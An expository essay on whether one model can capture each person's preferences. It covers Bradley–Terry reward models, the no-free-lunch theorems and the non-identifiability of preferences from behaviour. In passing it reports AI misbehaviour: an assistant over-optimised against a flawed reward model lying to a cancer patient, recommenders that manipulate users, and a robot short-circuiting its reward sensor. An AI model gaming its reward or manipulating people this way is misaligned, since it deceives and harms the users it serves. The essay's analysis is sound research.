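# Whether a single universal model of individual human preferences is achievable

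## What a universal model of preferences would have to do

A preference model is a computer program that predicts which of two or more options, such as two answers to a question, a person would prefer. Developers of AI assistants train such models on people's choices, then adjust the assistant until it produces answers that the model rates highly. A universal model of individual preferences would predict correctly for each person in every situation. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can build one. Part of the disagreement is about words, since people use "one model" to mean several things and do not always say what they would count as predicting a person's preferences correctly.

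*Characteristics of patients with advanced cancer preferring not to know prognosis* (van der Velden, van Laarhoven and colleagues, 2022) reports that, of 524 patients in seven Dutch hospitals, 363 said they wanted to know their chance of dying within a year and 161 said they did not. Suppose one patient from each group asks the same AI assistant the same question about survival. The first wants a percentage. The second wants a gentle answer without numbers, and a percentage would hurt her. Suppose the second patient is also a nurse on a cancer ward, and she wants the percentage when she asks at work about someone else with the same tumour.

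Guessing what a patient wants is hard even for people who have met the patient. The doctors in the Dutch study had each seen their patients at least once, but their guesses matched the patients' answers hardly better than chance (a kappa of 0.07, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Group averages help little. Women declined the figure more often than men, 37% against 25%, but most women still wanted it, so knowing a patient's sex would not change the best guess. Assuming that everyone wants the figure would be right for 69% of these patients and wrong for the other 161.

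### The terms

A preference here is a person's ranking of one option over another, whether or not their choices reflect it. Economists often use the narrower concept of a revealed preference, which they infer directly from choices. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trace much of current AI practice to this use of revealed preferences.

A reward function, which economists call a utility function, gives each option or outcome a number, with higher numbers for those a person wants more. Not every ranking can be represented this way, but a family of theorems, the most famous being von Neumann and Morgenstern's, proves that any ranking that obeys certain axioms of rationality can be. One of these axioms is transitivity, which requires that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

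A policy is a rule for what an agent does in each situation. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates the difference between policy and reward with a thermostat. The reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. One policy is to switch the heater on below 70°F and off above it. A badly tuned thermostat could have the same reward function and a much worse policy. An observer of people sees only the part of their policy that covers the situations they encounter, and never sees their reward function.

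The usual bridge from choices to rewards is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that the chance of choosing A over B is a logistic function of the difference between their rewards:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Let A be the answer with the percentage and B the gentle one. If the first patient's rewards are 2 for A and 1 for B, the difference is 1 and the formula gives a 73% chance that he picks A. A difference of 3 would give 95%, and equal rewards give 50%. The second patient's rewards are reversed, so the chance that she picks A is 27%. The formula depends only on the difference between the rewards, so 102 and 101 also give 73%, and the numbers have no natural zero.

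Developers train a reward model by collecting many such comparisons and adjusting a language model that outputs a score, so that the formula gives the observed choices as high a probability as possible. Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation that often works well. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that one can use it without believing that human values are literally a single number.

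### Three readings of "one model"

On the most literal reading, a universal model is a single reward function for everybody, which receives the question and the answer but no information about who is asking. Two people are enough to refute it if they sincerely rank the same options in opposite orders. The Dutch patients appear to provide 161 such counterexamples.

A defender could reply that the patients share one reward function and that the split is noise, since Bradley–Terry allows people to choose against their own ranking some of the time. Asking the patients twice would test this. If every patient had the same 69% chance of saying yes each time, only about 57% would give the same answer twice. A much higher figure would mean that the patients differ. Van der Velden's group asked only once, so their data cannot settle the question, though it would be odd if most patients who didn't want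 to hear their chance of dying had answered by mistake. A defender could instead redescribe the options, so that everyone prefers "the answer that suits this patient". But scoring that option requires information about the patient, so the reward function would no longer be shared.

A universal model of preferences has come to mean a person-conditioned model, one trained model that takes data about a person as input and predicts that person's preferences. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) contrasts a reward r(x, y) for answer y to question x, which is the same for all users, with a reward for the same pair that also depends on comparisons the user has already made. Disagreement between people does not rule out a person-conditioned model, because it can predict different preferences from different data. Such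 a model would be impossible if many people's preferences differed even though their available data looked alike, however rich the data became.

A universal model would also have to predict preferences for people, questions and situations outside its training data. Otherwise, a table listing people's recorded choices by name would count as a success, because it would be right about everything it contained.

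A universal model would have to account for the situation a person is in. If it learns "no numbers" from the nurse's evenings, it will fail her at work. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), a position paper, argues that the same user may want different responses when exploring a topic casually and when making a critical decision. *BenchPreS* (2026) tests how models handle this difficulty. Each of its ten invented users has a stored profile of about 152 attributes, five of which are preferences about things like tone or nickname. The model has to write on the user's behalf to recipients such as a tax official, with whom some of those preferences are out of place.

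The nurse could still have a single reward function. In *If We Succeed*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) defines preferences over "lotteries over complete futures", meaning gambles whose outcomes are whole courses of events. A single ranking of complete futures can rank highest a future in which she hears percentages on the ward and none at home. Her case refutes only a reward function that scores answers without the situation as an input. But nobody ever watches a person choose between complete futures, so a learner has to infer preferences over them from small choices made in particular places. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that the usual method can do this, because they expect reward models trained on judgments in one narrow context to be poor guides outside it.

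In the weakest reading, only the learning procedure has to be universal, and it can produce a separate model for each person. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) takes roughly this approach. Its method learns from many users how to adapt to a new one from a few examples. In one test, each new user supplies 50 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. The distinction between this approach and person-conditioned models isn't sharp. For example, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, use one network for everyone but adjust a set of weights inside it for each user.

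Evidence against this reading would be a group of people whom the procedure gets wrong however many choices they make, while a procedure with a different inductive bias gets them right. (Inductive bias is whatever a learner assumes beyond its data, which decides how it generalises to unseen cases.) The no-free-lunch theorems raise the question of whether every procedure must fail somewhere in this way. Disagreement between people would not count against this reading, because separate models can disagree as much as people do. A person with no settled ranking, whose answer depends on the wording or the time of day, would be a problem for every reading.

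### Three standards of success

The easiest standard to apply is whether the model predicts a person's choices. A researcher hides some of the choices, fits the model to the rest and counts how many of the hidden ones it predicts correctly.

Recovering what a person wants is different from predicting what they will do. Russell gives the example of someone who loses a game of chess because of a blunder. A machine that observed the move and assumed the player was perfectly rational might infer that the player preferred to lose. A model could predict that blunder and every later one without representing the player's desire to win. Knowing that the player wants to win is also not enough to predict which mistake they will make next.

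Preferences are easier to model in chess, where the players' goal is known, than in recommender systems. *Recommended Selves* (2026) considers a viewer who "hate-watches" a video and does not want more like it. A system that records only viewing behaviour cannot distinguish this viewer from a fan. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere* (2024) distinguishes revealed preferences, which are choices among the options a person notices, from considered preferences, which are the choices the same person would make with adequate information, more options and enough self-control. Considered preferences are one candidate for what a person wants, but they cannot be collected as data because, by definition, they concern choices that mostly never happen.

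Accurate predictions of a person's behavior can even be used against that person. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) simulates recommenders that are given different information about a user. One is given both the user's preferences and the user's irrationalities, which together determine how the user behaves, and it gets the user to watch its chosen video about 77% of the time. An aligned recommender has the same information but picks the video that best fits the user's preferences. Predictive accuracy would not distinguish the two systems, because they differ in how they use the information.

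The most demanding standard, at least for builders of powerful systems, is that the model be safe to optimise hard against. Training an assistant against a reward model pushes it towards the answers that score highest, including those the model overrates. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) defines over-optimisation as the regime in which raising the model's reward lowers the true reward. Earlier experiments by Gao and colleagues found that true reward typically rises at first and then falls as training moves the assistant further from its starting point.

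More data pushes that point outward, but slowly. Aouad and colleagues used a large reward model in place of the human judge, trained much smaller models on up to 300,000 of its comparisons, and found that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million would therefore multiply the gain by about 1.4, provided the assistant is also allowed to move further from its starting point.

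An imperfect model can still pass this test. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest example, a model that overstates every reward by the same constant. It still ranks answers perfectly, so picking its favourite out of any number of answers does no harm. Errors matter when they affect which answers the optimiser selects. Suppose a model of the second patient is right about 95 ordinary pairs of answers in 100 but overrates confident promises of a cure. It would do very well on a prediction test, but an assistant optimised against it would lie to her about her chances of a cure.

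### Russell's billions of models

In April 2024, Nathan Gardels, editor-in-chief of the magazine *Noema*, argued in *The Babelian Tower Of AI Alignment* that human values are too diverse for one universal model, and that there is no agreed conception of the good life for an AI system to follow. Russell objected that no one he knows of in alignment research believes in "a single universal set of human 'values'" to put into the machine, as Gardels reports in *Human-Compatible AI*.

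Russell pointed to a passage in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* in which he uses "value" as economists do, to mean how desirable anything is, "from pizza to paradise". He proposes that machines learn to predict which life each person would prefer, while treating the predictions as uncertain and incomplete. In principle, he writes, a machine could learn "billions of different predictive preference models", one for each person on Earth. He thinks this is not much to ask, since Facebook already kept more than two billion individual profiles.

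This rejects the shared reward function but not the other two senses of universality, one of which it requires. Nobody is going to design eight billion models by hand, so either one procedure fits them all or one large model produces each of them from data about the person. In both cases, a single set of assumptions about how behaviour relates to preference has to hold for everyone. Differences in how people's behaviour expresses their values would be an objection to this, but the diversity of values that Gardels describes is not.

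The Facebook comparison shows that storing billions of profiles is feasible, and perhaps that predicting clicks from them is too. But Russell asks for a prediction of which life a person would prefer, and no record of clicks can show whether that prediction is right. In his own essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he complains that the algorithms that select social media content learn to manipulate people so that their clicks become easier to predict. A "predictive preference model" could be judged by how well it predicts either a person's choices or the life they would prefer, and Facebook is a precedent only for predicting choices.

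Russell also told Gardels that plurality is manageable once the models exist, because a machine that maximises the sum of everyone's utilities will follow Chinese preferences where only Chinese people are affected, follow American ones where only Americans are, and make trade-offs where both are. Adding utilities requires a common unit, which choices don't provide. Aouad and colleagues write the Bradley–Terry formula with a noise scale that divides the difference in reward. A difference of 1 with a noise scale of 1 gives a 73% chance of choosing A, and so does a difference of 10 with a noise scale of 10. A patient who mildly wants the percentage would therefore leave the same record as one who wants it ten times as much but chooses with ten times the noise. In *If We Succeed*, Russell lists comparing preferences between people as an open problem. He also lists the problem that preferences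 change with experience, which complicates the phrase "one for each person" because a machine built to help someone has to help the person of 2022, the person of 2035, or some average of the two.

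## What the no-free-lunch theorems rule out

The no-free-lunch theorems are results in learning theory about how well any algorithm can do across all possible problems. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, note that people often cite the theorems to argue that no general-purpose algorithm exists. If that argument were sound, even the weakest kind of universal model, one procedure that fits a separate model to each person, would be impossible.

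### The theorem

The relevant version concerns supervised learning, which is learning from examples that come with the right answer. *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance* (Schaffer, 1994) and *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) prove forms of it. The setting is a finite list of cases, each with a right answer of yes or no. A problem is one complete assignment of right answers to cases. A learning algorithm is any rule that takes the answers to some of the cases, the training data, and guesses the others. Its error is the fraction of those guesses that are wrong. The theorem states that every algorithm's error is exactly 1/2 when averaged over all possible problems with equal weight.

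The proof pairs problems that both fit the training data and differ only in whether the answer for one unseen case is "yes" or "no". Whatever the algorithm guesses for that case, it is right in one problem and wrong in the other. The same holds for every unseen case, so the average error over all such problems is 1/2.

The restriction to unseen cases matters because otherwise an algorithm that memorised its training data would beat one that ignored it. The way errors are counted also matters. In a 1995 working paper, Wolpert pointed out that the equivalence holds when each guess is scored as right or wrong, but not for squared error. In the uniform average, a preference model that always commits to an option has a squared error of 0.5, while one that gives every option a 50% chance has an error of 0.25 each time. The second model does better even though it has learned nothing about anyone.

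Cross-validation holds back some data and chooses whichever algorithm predicts it best. Hiding some of a person's choices to test a preference model is a version of this. Anti-cross-validation chooses whichever algorithm predicts the held-back data worst. Wolpert drew the corollary that, averaged over all problems, the two methods do equally well on unseen cases.

### Three days of oatmeal

*The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives a small worked example about taste. Someone eats a bowl of oatmeal every morning, and an algorithm predicts from the previous mornings whether today's will be tasty (T) or not (N). Over three days, there are eight possible histories. There are 2^7 = 128 possible algorithms, because each needs a guess for each of seven possible pasts: nothing yet, T, N, TT, TN, NT and NN.

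Consider two algorithms that both guess T on the first morning. After that, one repeats yesterday's verdict and the other reverses it.

| History | Error of the repeater | Error of the reverser |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 2/3 |
| TTN | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| TNT | 2/3 | 0 |
| TNN | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| NTT | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| NTN | 1 | 1/3 |
| NNT | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| NNN | 1/3 | 1 |

Each algorithm has error 0 in one history, 1/3 in three, 2/3 in three and 1 in one, and so do the other 126 algorithms. This is because we can work out the history from an algorithm's rule and its record of hits and misses. If it guessed T on the first day and missed, the first day was N. We then know what it guessed for the second day, so we can use the next hit or miss to work out what the second day was, and the third day follows in the same way. Each of the eight possible records therefore belongs to exactly one history. One record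 has no misses, three have one, three have two and one has three.

The repeater and the reverser perform differently in only four histories. The repeater does better with people whose verdict never changes (TTT and NNN), and the reverser with people whose verdict flips every day (TNT and NTN). Anyone who prefers the repeater is assuming that steady people are more common than those who flip. That assumption is an inductive bias, and three days of data about one person cannot supply it.

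### Ten options and forty-five comparisons

Suppose there are ten possible answers to the cancer patient's question about survival, numbered from 1, which avoids the subject, to 10, which gives the percentage. A program shows her two answers at a time, records which she prefers, and tries to predict her choices for the remaining pairs. Ten answers make 45 pairs, so there are 2^45 possible patterns of choices, about 35 trillion. If all the patterns were equally likely, then even after 44 choices the program could predict the last one no better than chance.

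Transitivity leaves only the patterns that come from a ranking. Ten options have 10! = 3,628,800 rankings, so about one pattern in ten million remains. Identifying one ranking takes about 22 bits of information. A yes-or-no answer supplies at most one bit, and 22 well-chosen questions are enough, so the program can infer the other 23 answers. If every ranking is equally likely and she prefers A to B, the chance that she also prefers A to C rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If she then prefers B to C, it rises to 1. Any model that gives each option a reward assumes transitivity. Bradley–Terry is one such model, though it allows for noise in the answers.

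A stronger assumption is that her preferences are single-peaked. *On the Likelihood of Single-Peaked Preferences* (2015) defines preferences over options arranged along a line as single-peaked if the person's liking rises along the line, falls along it, or rises to a peak and then falls. With seven options numbered in order along the line, the best-to-worst ranking 4, 5, 6, 3, 2, 7, 1 is single-peaked because the options on either side of 4 get steadily worse with distance from it. The patient would have a favourite degree of frankness and like answers less the further they were from it on either side.

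If the program is given the line, only 2^9 = 512 rankings of the ten answers remain. Her least favourite must be answer 1 or answer 10. Once that is removed, her least favourite of the other nine is at one end of what is left. After nine such two-way choices only her favourite remains, so nine questions settle all 45 comparisons. If the answers also have known positions on a scale and she always prefers whichever is nearer her ideal point, her ranking depends only on where that point falls among the midpoints between pairs of answers. There are at most 45 midpoints and so at most 46 rankings, which six questions are enough to tell apart.

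Each assumption lets a program ask fewer questions by inferring the remaining answers, but those inferences are wrong for anyone whose preferences violate the assumption. For example, someone who prefers 3 to 5, 5 to 8 and 8 to 3 has no ranking of the three. A program that asked her only the first two questions would infer the wrong answer to the third, and no reward function could reproduce all three answers.

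A violation of single-peakedness can do more damage. Suppose the patient wants either the exact percentage or silence, and finds hints worse than both. Her true ranking is 10, 1, 9, 2, 8, 3, 7, 4, 6, 5. The program asks her to choose between 1 and 10, she chooses 10, and it concludes that 1 is her least favourite answer, when it is her second favourite. It then asks her to choose between 10 and each of the other answers. She chooses 10 every time, and the program concludes that she wants as much frankness as possible. The nine preferences it recorded are correct, but 20 of the 36 it inferred are wrong. Tossing a coin would get 18 of them wrong on average. Her nine answers would not reveal the mistake, because a person who did want maximum frankness would have given the same ones.

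Real assistants rarely produce the same set of answers twice, and transitivity can't help rank an answer that nobody has yet compared with another. A reward model therefore also has to assume that answers alike in certain respects deserve similar rewards, and the choice of those respects is another inductive bias.

### From one person to the next

A person-conditioned model is meant to ask each person fewer questions by using other people's answers. The theorem applies here too if each case is a person together with a pair of options. A thousand people and 45 pairs make 45,000 cases. If every combination of answers were equally likely, complete answers from 999 people would leave every answer from the thousandth at even odds. More generally, data about other people would be useless for predicting a newcomer's preferences if hers were independent of theirs, so that learning theirs never changed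 the odds of hers. Even guessing that a new Dutch patient wants the figure because 69% of earlier ones did assumes that she comes from a similar population. The bounds discussed later, in which the error in predicting a newcomer's preferences shrinks as developers sample more people, also need a similar assumption.

People can judge options along the same line, such as from least to most frank, and still prefer different ones. *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries* (Conitzer, 2014) shows that if a program has either that line or one other person's complete ranking, the number of questions it must ask to learn a newcomer's ranking grows only in proportion to the number of options. The other person's ranking helps even if the two disagree about almost everything, because it carries information about the line they share. That ranking could mislead if the newcomer judges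 by warmth and the other person by frankness.

It is also hard to tell from data alone whose answers are worth using. In *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (2020), Hanneke and Kpotufe study algorithms that use data from many related tasks to do well on one of them. Even when all the tasks share the same best rule, no algorithm that has only the data can guarantee results that improve as tasks are added while the amount of data per task stays fixed. A simple procedure gets near the optimum if it is also given a ranking of the tasks by how close they are to the target task. In *When More Data Doesn't Help* (2026), Hanneke and Xu prove that no algorithm without such extra information can guarantee the best possible rate, however much data each task has.

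Treating each person as a task is a strained analogy. Hanneke and Xu's proof requires the number of tasks to grow exponentially with the data per task. With only eight billion people, that condition may fail once each person has answered a few dozen questions. Still, a developer who wants to pool people's answers efficiently would do well to find out which people resemble each other, not just collect more answers.

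### The reply from structure

Most objections are to the equal weights. *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?*, a reply to Schaffer, accepts the theorem but argues that it is relevant only in a uniformly random universe. Learning is impossible in such a universe, so all learning algorithms do equally well there. AISafety.info, a site that explains AI risk, similarly argues that to be generally intelligent, an AI system needs to perform well only in our universe. A preference model likewise needs to work only for actual people. Even if no two people alive agreed on all 45 comparisons, humanity would account for fewer than one in 4,000 of the possible patterns.

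In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) calls the uniform distribution over problems a tool for proving results about other distributions, and does not defend it as a description of the world. His more general result is that an algorithm's expected performance is an inner product, the sum over all possible problems of its performance on each problem times that problem's probability. An algorithm therefore does well to the extent that it performs well on the problems that actually occur. He adds that showing the real distribution isn't uniform does not by itself show which algorithm suits it.

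In response, Lattimore and Hutter propose giving simpler problems more weight. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given string of answers. A million ones in a row have a very short program, while a million coin tosses almost certainly need one about a million bits long. If the weights fall exponentially with this length, some algorithm has an average error below 1/2, so there is a free lunch, but a small one. They call the result "extremely weak". In *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016) reach a similar result for search, where an algorithm looks for the best option instead of predicting answers. Weighting by simplicity gives some algorithms an advantage, but under mild assumptions no computable algorithm does much better than searching at random.

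A bias towards simplicity can still fail if the training data are one-sided. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of predicting the first digit of each of the sixteen four-digit binary strings. If the training data are the eight strings that begin with 0, the simplest rule that fits is "always 0", which is wrong for the other eight. Choosing the training strings at random would very probably prevent this. A record of only the nurse's evenings would be one-sided in the same way.

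Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, offer evidence that real problems and neural networks share a bias towards simplicity. They used networks to compress the labels of real datasets well below the size that random labels would need. They also rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as clicks and airline delays, into images with no spatial structure, and networks designed for vision still predicted the labels well. GPT-3 gave exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences that needed longer formulas. Even untrained GPT-2 networks with random weights tended to produce simple sequences. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the theorems are not directly relevant to building real models.

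Wolpert replies that arguments of this kind assume a particular distribution over problems, which is consistent with the theorem. His logic is right, but someone building a preference model only needs the assumption to be true of people. The clicks are modest evidence that it is true of some choices. It is a separate question how simple one person's preferences are relative to the amount of data she will ever supply. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that if a developer uses 20,000 held-out cases to choose the best of 100 million candidate models, there is a more than 99% probability that the result overstates the chosen model's accuracy by less than 3.4 percentage points. That margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of cases, so with the 50 comparisons that each new user supplied in the Reddit summary test, it would be twenty times as wide, which is too wide to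 be useful. A bias towards simple explanations also does not help when the task is to infer a person's reward function from behaviour, as the next section explains.

### Algorithms that take their assumptions as an input

Sterkenburg and Grünwald think that Wolpert needed to justify the equal weights, and that no one has to show that the world is simple. They also argue that the theorem treats a learning algorithm as a function of data alone, while many standard methods also take a set of candidate rules as input. The user supplies the candidates, and with them the inductive bias. We can reasonably require the method to do nearly as well as the best candidate.

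Empirical risk minimisation, which picks the candidate with the fewest errors on the training data, meets this standard. If the training cases are independent random draws, its expected error exceeds that of the best candidate by at most

√(ln M / 2n)

where M is the number of candidates and n the number of training cases. For the patient's ten answers and 200 randomly chosen comparisons, this comes to 12 percentage points if the candidates are the 512 single-peaked rankings, 19 points if they are all the rankings and 28 points if they are all 2^45 patterns. Narrower assumptions give a tighter guarantee. The guarantee holds even for the patient who wants the percentage or silence, but it is worthless to her, because the best single-peaked ranking gets 20 of her 45 comparisons wrong, an error of 44%.

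The program could use the data to choose between the three sets of candidates, by fitting one ranking or pattern from each set to half of the comparisons and keeping whichever predicted the other half best. By a similar formula from Sterkenburg and Grünwald, the program's expected error would be within about 7 points of the best of the three. Anti-cross-validation, which keeps whichever predicted the other half worst, would tend to pick the worst of them. This is a good reason to prefer cross-validation, provided that the comparisons we care about resemble the ones we have. It doesn't apply when a developer tests a model on evening conversations and deploys it on a hospital ward.

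Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit that the choice of candidates must still be justified, and that the justification will rest on further assumptions. They also note that method and candidate set are hard to separate in deep learning. This applies to current preference models, which are large neural networks. Their inductive bias is spread over the architecture and the training, and nobody has written it down as a list of candidates to compare with what people are like.

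### Results that need no average

Sterkenburg and Grünwald also give a version of the theorem without weights, so rejecting the equal weights is not enough to dismiss the theorem. In this version, for any algorithm that uses only data, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other algorithm does well.

*Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (Belot, 2020) proves stronger results of this kind for infinite sequences of zeros and ones. A method receives the digits one at a time and predicts the next, and it succeeds if from some point on it is always right. Every method succeeds on a countable infinity of sequences, which could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and fails on an uncountable infinity, which is larger. This is because once a method stops making mistakes, its own predictions determine the rest of the sequence. Each sequence it succeeds on is therefore determined by some finite opening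 stretch, and there are only countably many of those. Belot also considers a looser standard that allows mistakes forever as long as they become vanishingly rare. Each method then succeeds on uncountably many sequences, but they still form a negligible set in a precise topological sense.

Each method also has an "evil twin", which always predicts the opposite and succeeds only where the original fails. The counterpart for a preference model is a person who looks up the model's prediction and does the reverse. She can defeat any model whose predictions she can see, but a model that fails to predict her choices might still learn what she wants, which may be to be unpredictable.

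A more encouraging result in the same paper is that, for any method and any countable collection of sequences, some other method succeeds on the whole collection and on everything the first could learn. If each person is treated as an endless sequence of yes-or-no answers, fixed regardless of what any model predicts, then some single method eventually predicts everyone perfectly, because there are only finitely many people. This offers little reassurance, since the proof builds the method from the sequences themselves, much like the table of recorded choices that would make universality trivial. The theorems do rule out a method that would work for every possible person, but this result means that no theorem of this kind can show that actual people are too varied for one method.

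### Consequences for the three kinds of universal model

A shared reward function has the strongest inductive bias of the three. It is built on the assumption that a newcomer ranks answers as everyone else does, so it can predict her choices before she has made any. The evidence against that assumption is that people disagree, not the no-free-lunch theorems, which apply equally to every alternative.

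A person-conditioned model needs an assumption about how people's preferences are related, such as a single dimension along which everyone judges or a measure of how similar people are to each other. It can learn the details from data about many people, but only if its designers or its architecture have already limited the kinds of relation it can learn. The designers don't have to know the right relation in advance, because they can test several on people left out of the training data. The results apply to future users only to the extent that those users resemble the people in the test.

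If each person has a separate model, the procedure must assume something about how one person's answers are related. For any such procedure, we can describe a possible person whom it gets wrong and another procedure gets right. The single-peaked program, for example, got the patient wrong, and a program that assumed only transitivity would not have. Whether many such people exist is an empirical question, and sometimes an easy one to investigate. Asking the patient one more question, whether she preferred silence to a hint, would have shown that the single-peaked program's prediction was wrong.

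## Why behaviour alone does not reveal what a person wants

Suppose a man says he is on a diet but eats a slice of chocolate cake every night. A program could predict all his choices perfectly without determining whether he wants the cake, or wants to lose weight and keeps failing. Anyone who builds an assistant for him needs to know which, because the assistant will either keep cake in the house or not.

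The no-free-lunch theorems are about prediction, so they no longer matter once a program predicts everything. But Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann show that even complete knowledge of a person's behaviour does not reveal what the person wants, unless we add assumptions about how the person turns wants into actions. This is true even for a single person, so it applies to a shared reward function, a person-conditioned model and separate models for each person.

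### Inverse reinforcement learning and its ordinary ambiguities

In reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function and a program finds, by trial and error, a policy that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). According to Rawat and Rust's survey, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Ng and Russell wanted to model how people and animals learn, and to give machines goals that are hard to write down. For example, nobody knows what reward function would train a robot to scramble an egg.

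The observer knows the agent's possible states and actions, how likely each action is to lead to each next state, and a discount factor, which is how much a reward shrinks for each step of delay. The observer also knows the agent's policy and assumes it is optimal. Ng and Russell worked out which reward functions are consistent with all this. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) restates their theorem that a policy is optimal exactly when the agent could never gain by taking a different action once and then going back to the policy. Each comparison between following the policy and deviating once is a linear inequality in the rewards.

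If a dieter eats cake one evening, that choice is consistent with very different preferences. Eating the cake brings a reward of c tonight, and leaving it brings one day of feeling fit, worth h, tomorrow. If the discount factor is 0.9 a day, eating is optimal when c ≥ 0.9h. He might value the two equally (c = 1, h = 1), care only about cake (c = 1, h = 0), care about neither (c = 0, h = 0) or dislike being fit (c = 1, h = −1). Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, that rule selects c = 1 and h = −1, which means he dislikes being fit.

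Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, does not change what the agent should do. In Amin and Singh's example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 are equivalent to 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Any behaviour is optimal for a man who cares about nothing, so no experiment can rule out the possibility that a person is like him. Amin and Singh therefore only require a method to identify agents who care about something.

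Observing the dieter in more environments can remove the remaining ambiguity. Suppose an experimenter can vary how many fit days he gets for leaving the cake. He eats it when leaving it would bring three fit days, which are worth 0.9h + 0.81h + 0.73h = 2.44h to him tonight. He leaves it when a fourth fit day raises the total to 3.10h. So c is between 2.4 and 3.1 times h, and offering him a gamble on the fourth day would narrow the range further. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can set the transition probabilities freely needs only a logarithmic number of experiments to recover the whole reward function, apart from its scale and its zero.

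Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove a related result for agents whose choices are partly random in a known way. Watching such an agent pursue the same rewards under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, resolves the ambiguity. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) explains that an observer with only one environment needs further assumptions. Economists often assume a value for the reward of one action. Rawat and Rust describe a study of people reading serialised fiction in which researchers set the reward for giving up on the story to zero.

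All of these methods assume that the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into choices. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) relaxes this assumption. It considers an agent that is still learning to act well, about which the observer knows only that its average regret shrinks towards zero. In general, the observer can then recover only the agent's favourite action in each state. The observer would learn that the dieter's favourite is cake, but not whether he would rather have fruit or cheese if the cake ran out.

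### Splitting a person into a planner and a reward

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) point out that any method of inferring preferences from behaviour needs a model of how preferences lead to behaviour, and that in people the true relationship is very complex. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) ask what happens if we try to infer this model along with the preferences instead of assuming one.

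They describe a person as a pair (p, R). R is the reward function, and p is the planner, which takes a reward function as input and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, biases and weaknesses. If π is the policy we observe, a pair is compatible with it when

p(R) = π

The observer has to find the right pair among the compatible ones. To make this as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows π completely, including what the dieter would do in situations he will never meet. π also covers everything he would say, because speech is behaviour too.

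Even the experiment with the fit days does not settle how much the dieter values cake. He ate the cake when leaving it would bring three fit days and left it when that would bring four. We concluded that cake is worth 2.4 to 3.1 fit days to him, which assumes that he discounts the future by 0.9 a day and makes no mistakes. If he instead gives everything after tonight only half the weight he thinks it deserves, which economists call present bias, the same choices imply that cake is worth only 1.2 to 1.5 fit days. Suppose that one evening leaving the cake would bring two fit days, worth 1.71 fit days after discounting. He eats the cake under either explanation, but this is a mistake only if he is present-biased, in which case an assistant that hid the cake would have helped him.

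More observations can rule out some combinations of preferences and rationality. If a man who eats cake at night throws the rest away every morning, he is not a rational man who simply likes having cake around. But he could be a rational man who enjoys eating cake at night and throwing it away in the morning, because a reward function can assign any value to any action in any state.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove this in general with their first theorem. For every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof, which they call trivial, uses a planner that ignores its input and always returns the policy. Conversely, for any planner and any policy it can produce, some reward function makes it produce that policy. The dieter's behaviour therefore puts no restriction on what he wants, and very little on how he plans. Observing him in extra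 environments doesn't help, because π already covers every environment, whereas it helped Amin and Singh because they had assumed a perfect planner.

The theorem concerns only the second standard of success, recovering what a person wants, and doesn't limit prediction. Armstrong and Mindermann assume from the start that the observer has a model that predicts every hidden choice correctly. All compatible pairs give the same predictions, so a test on hidden choices can't distinguish between them. Predicting what the dieter would say he wanted after a year of careful reflection is also a prediction of behaviour. Treating that answer as what he really wants may be sensible, but it is an additional assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann see their result as an instance of Hume's point that we can't derive what ought to be from a description of what is.

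### How much a wrong answer can cost

An assistant might not need the right reward function if it could find a course of action that was tolerable whatever the dieter wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result that limits this approach, from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017). That paper studies agents whose observed reward may be false, such as a household robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the maximum reading. If the true reward and the way the signal distorts it could both be anything, every policy has a worst-case regret at least half that of the worst policy.

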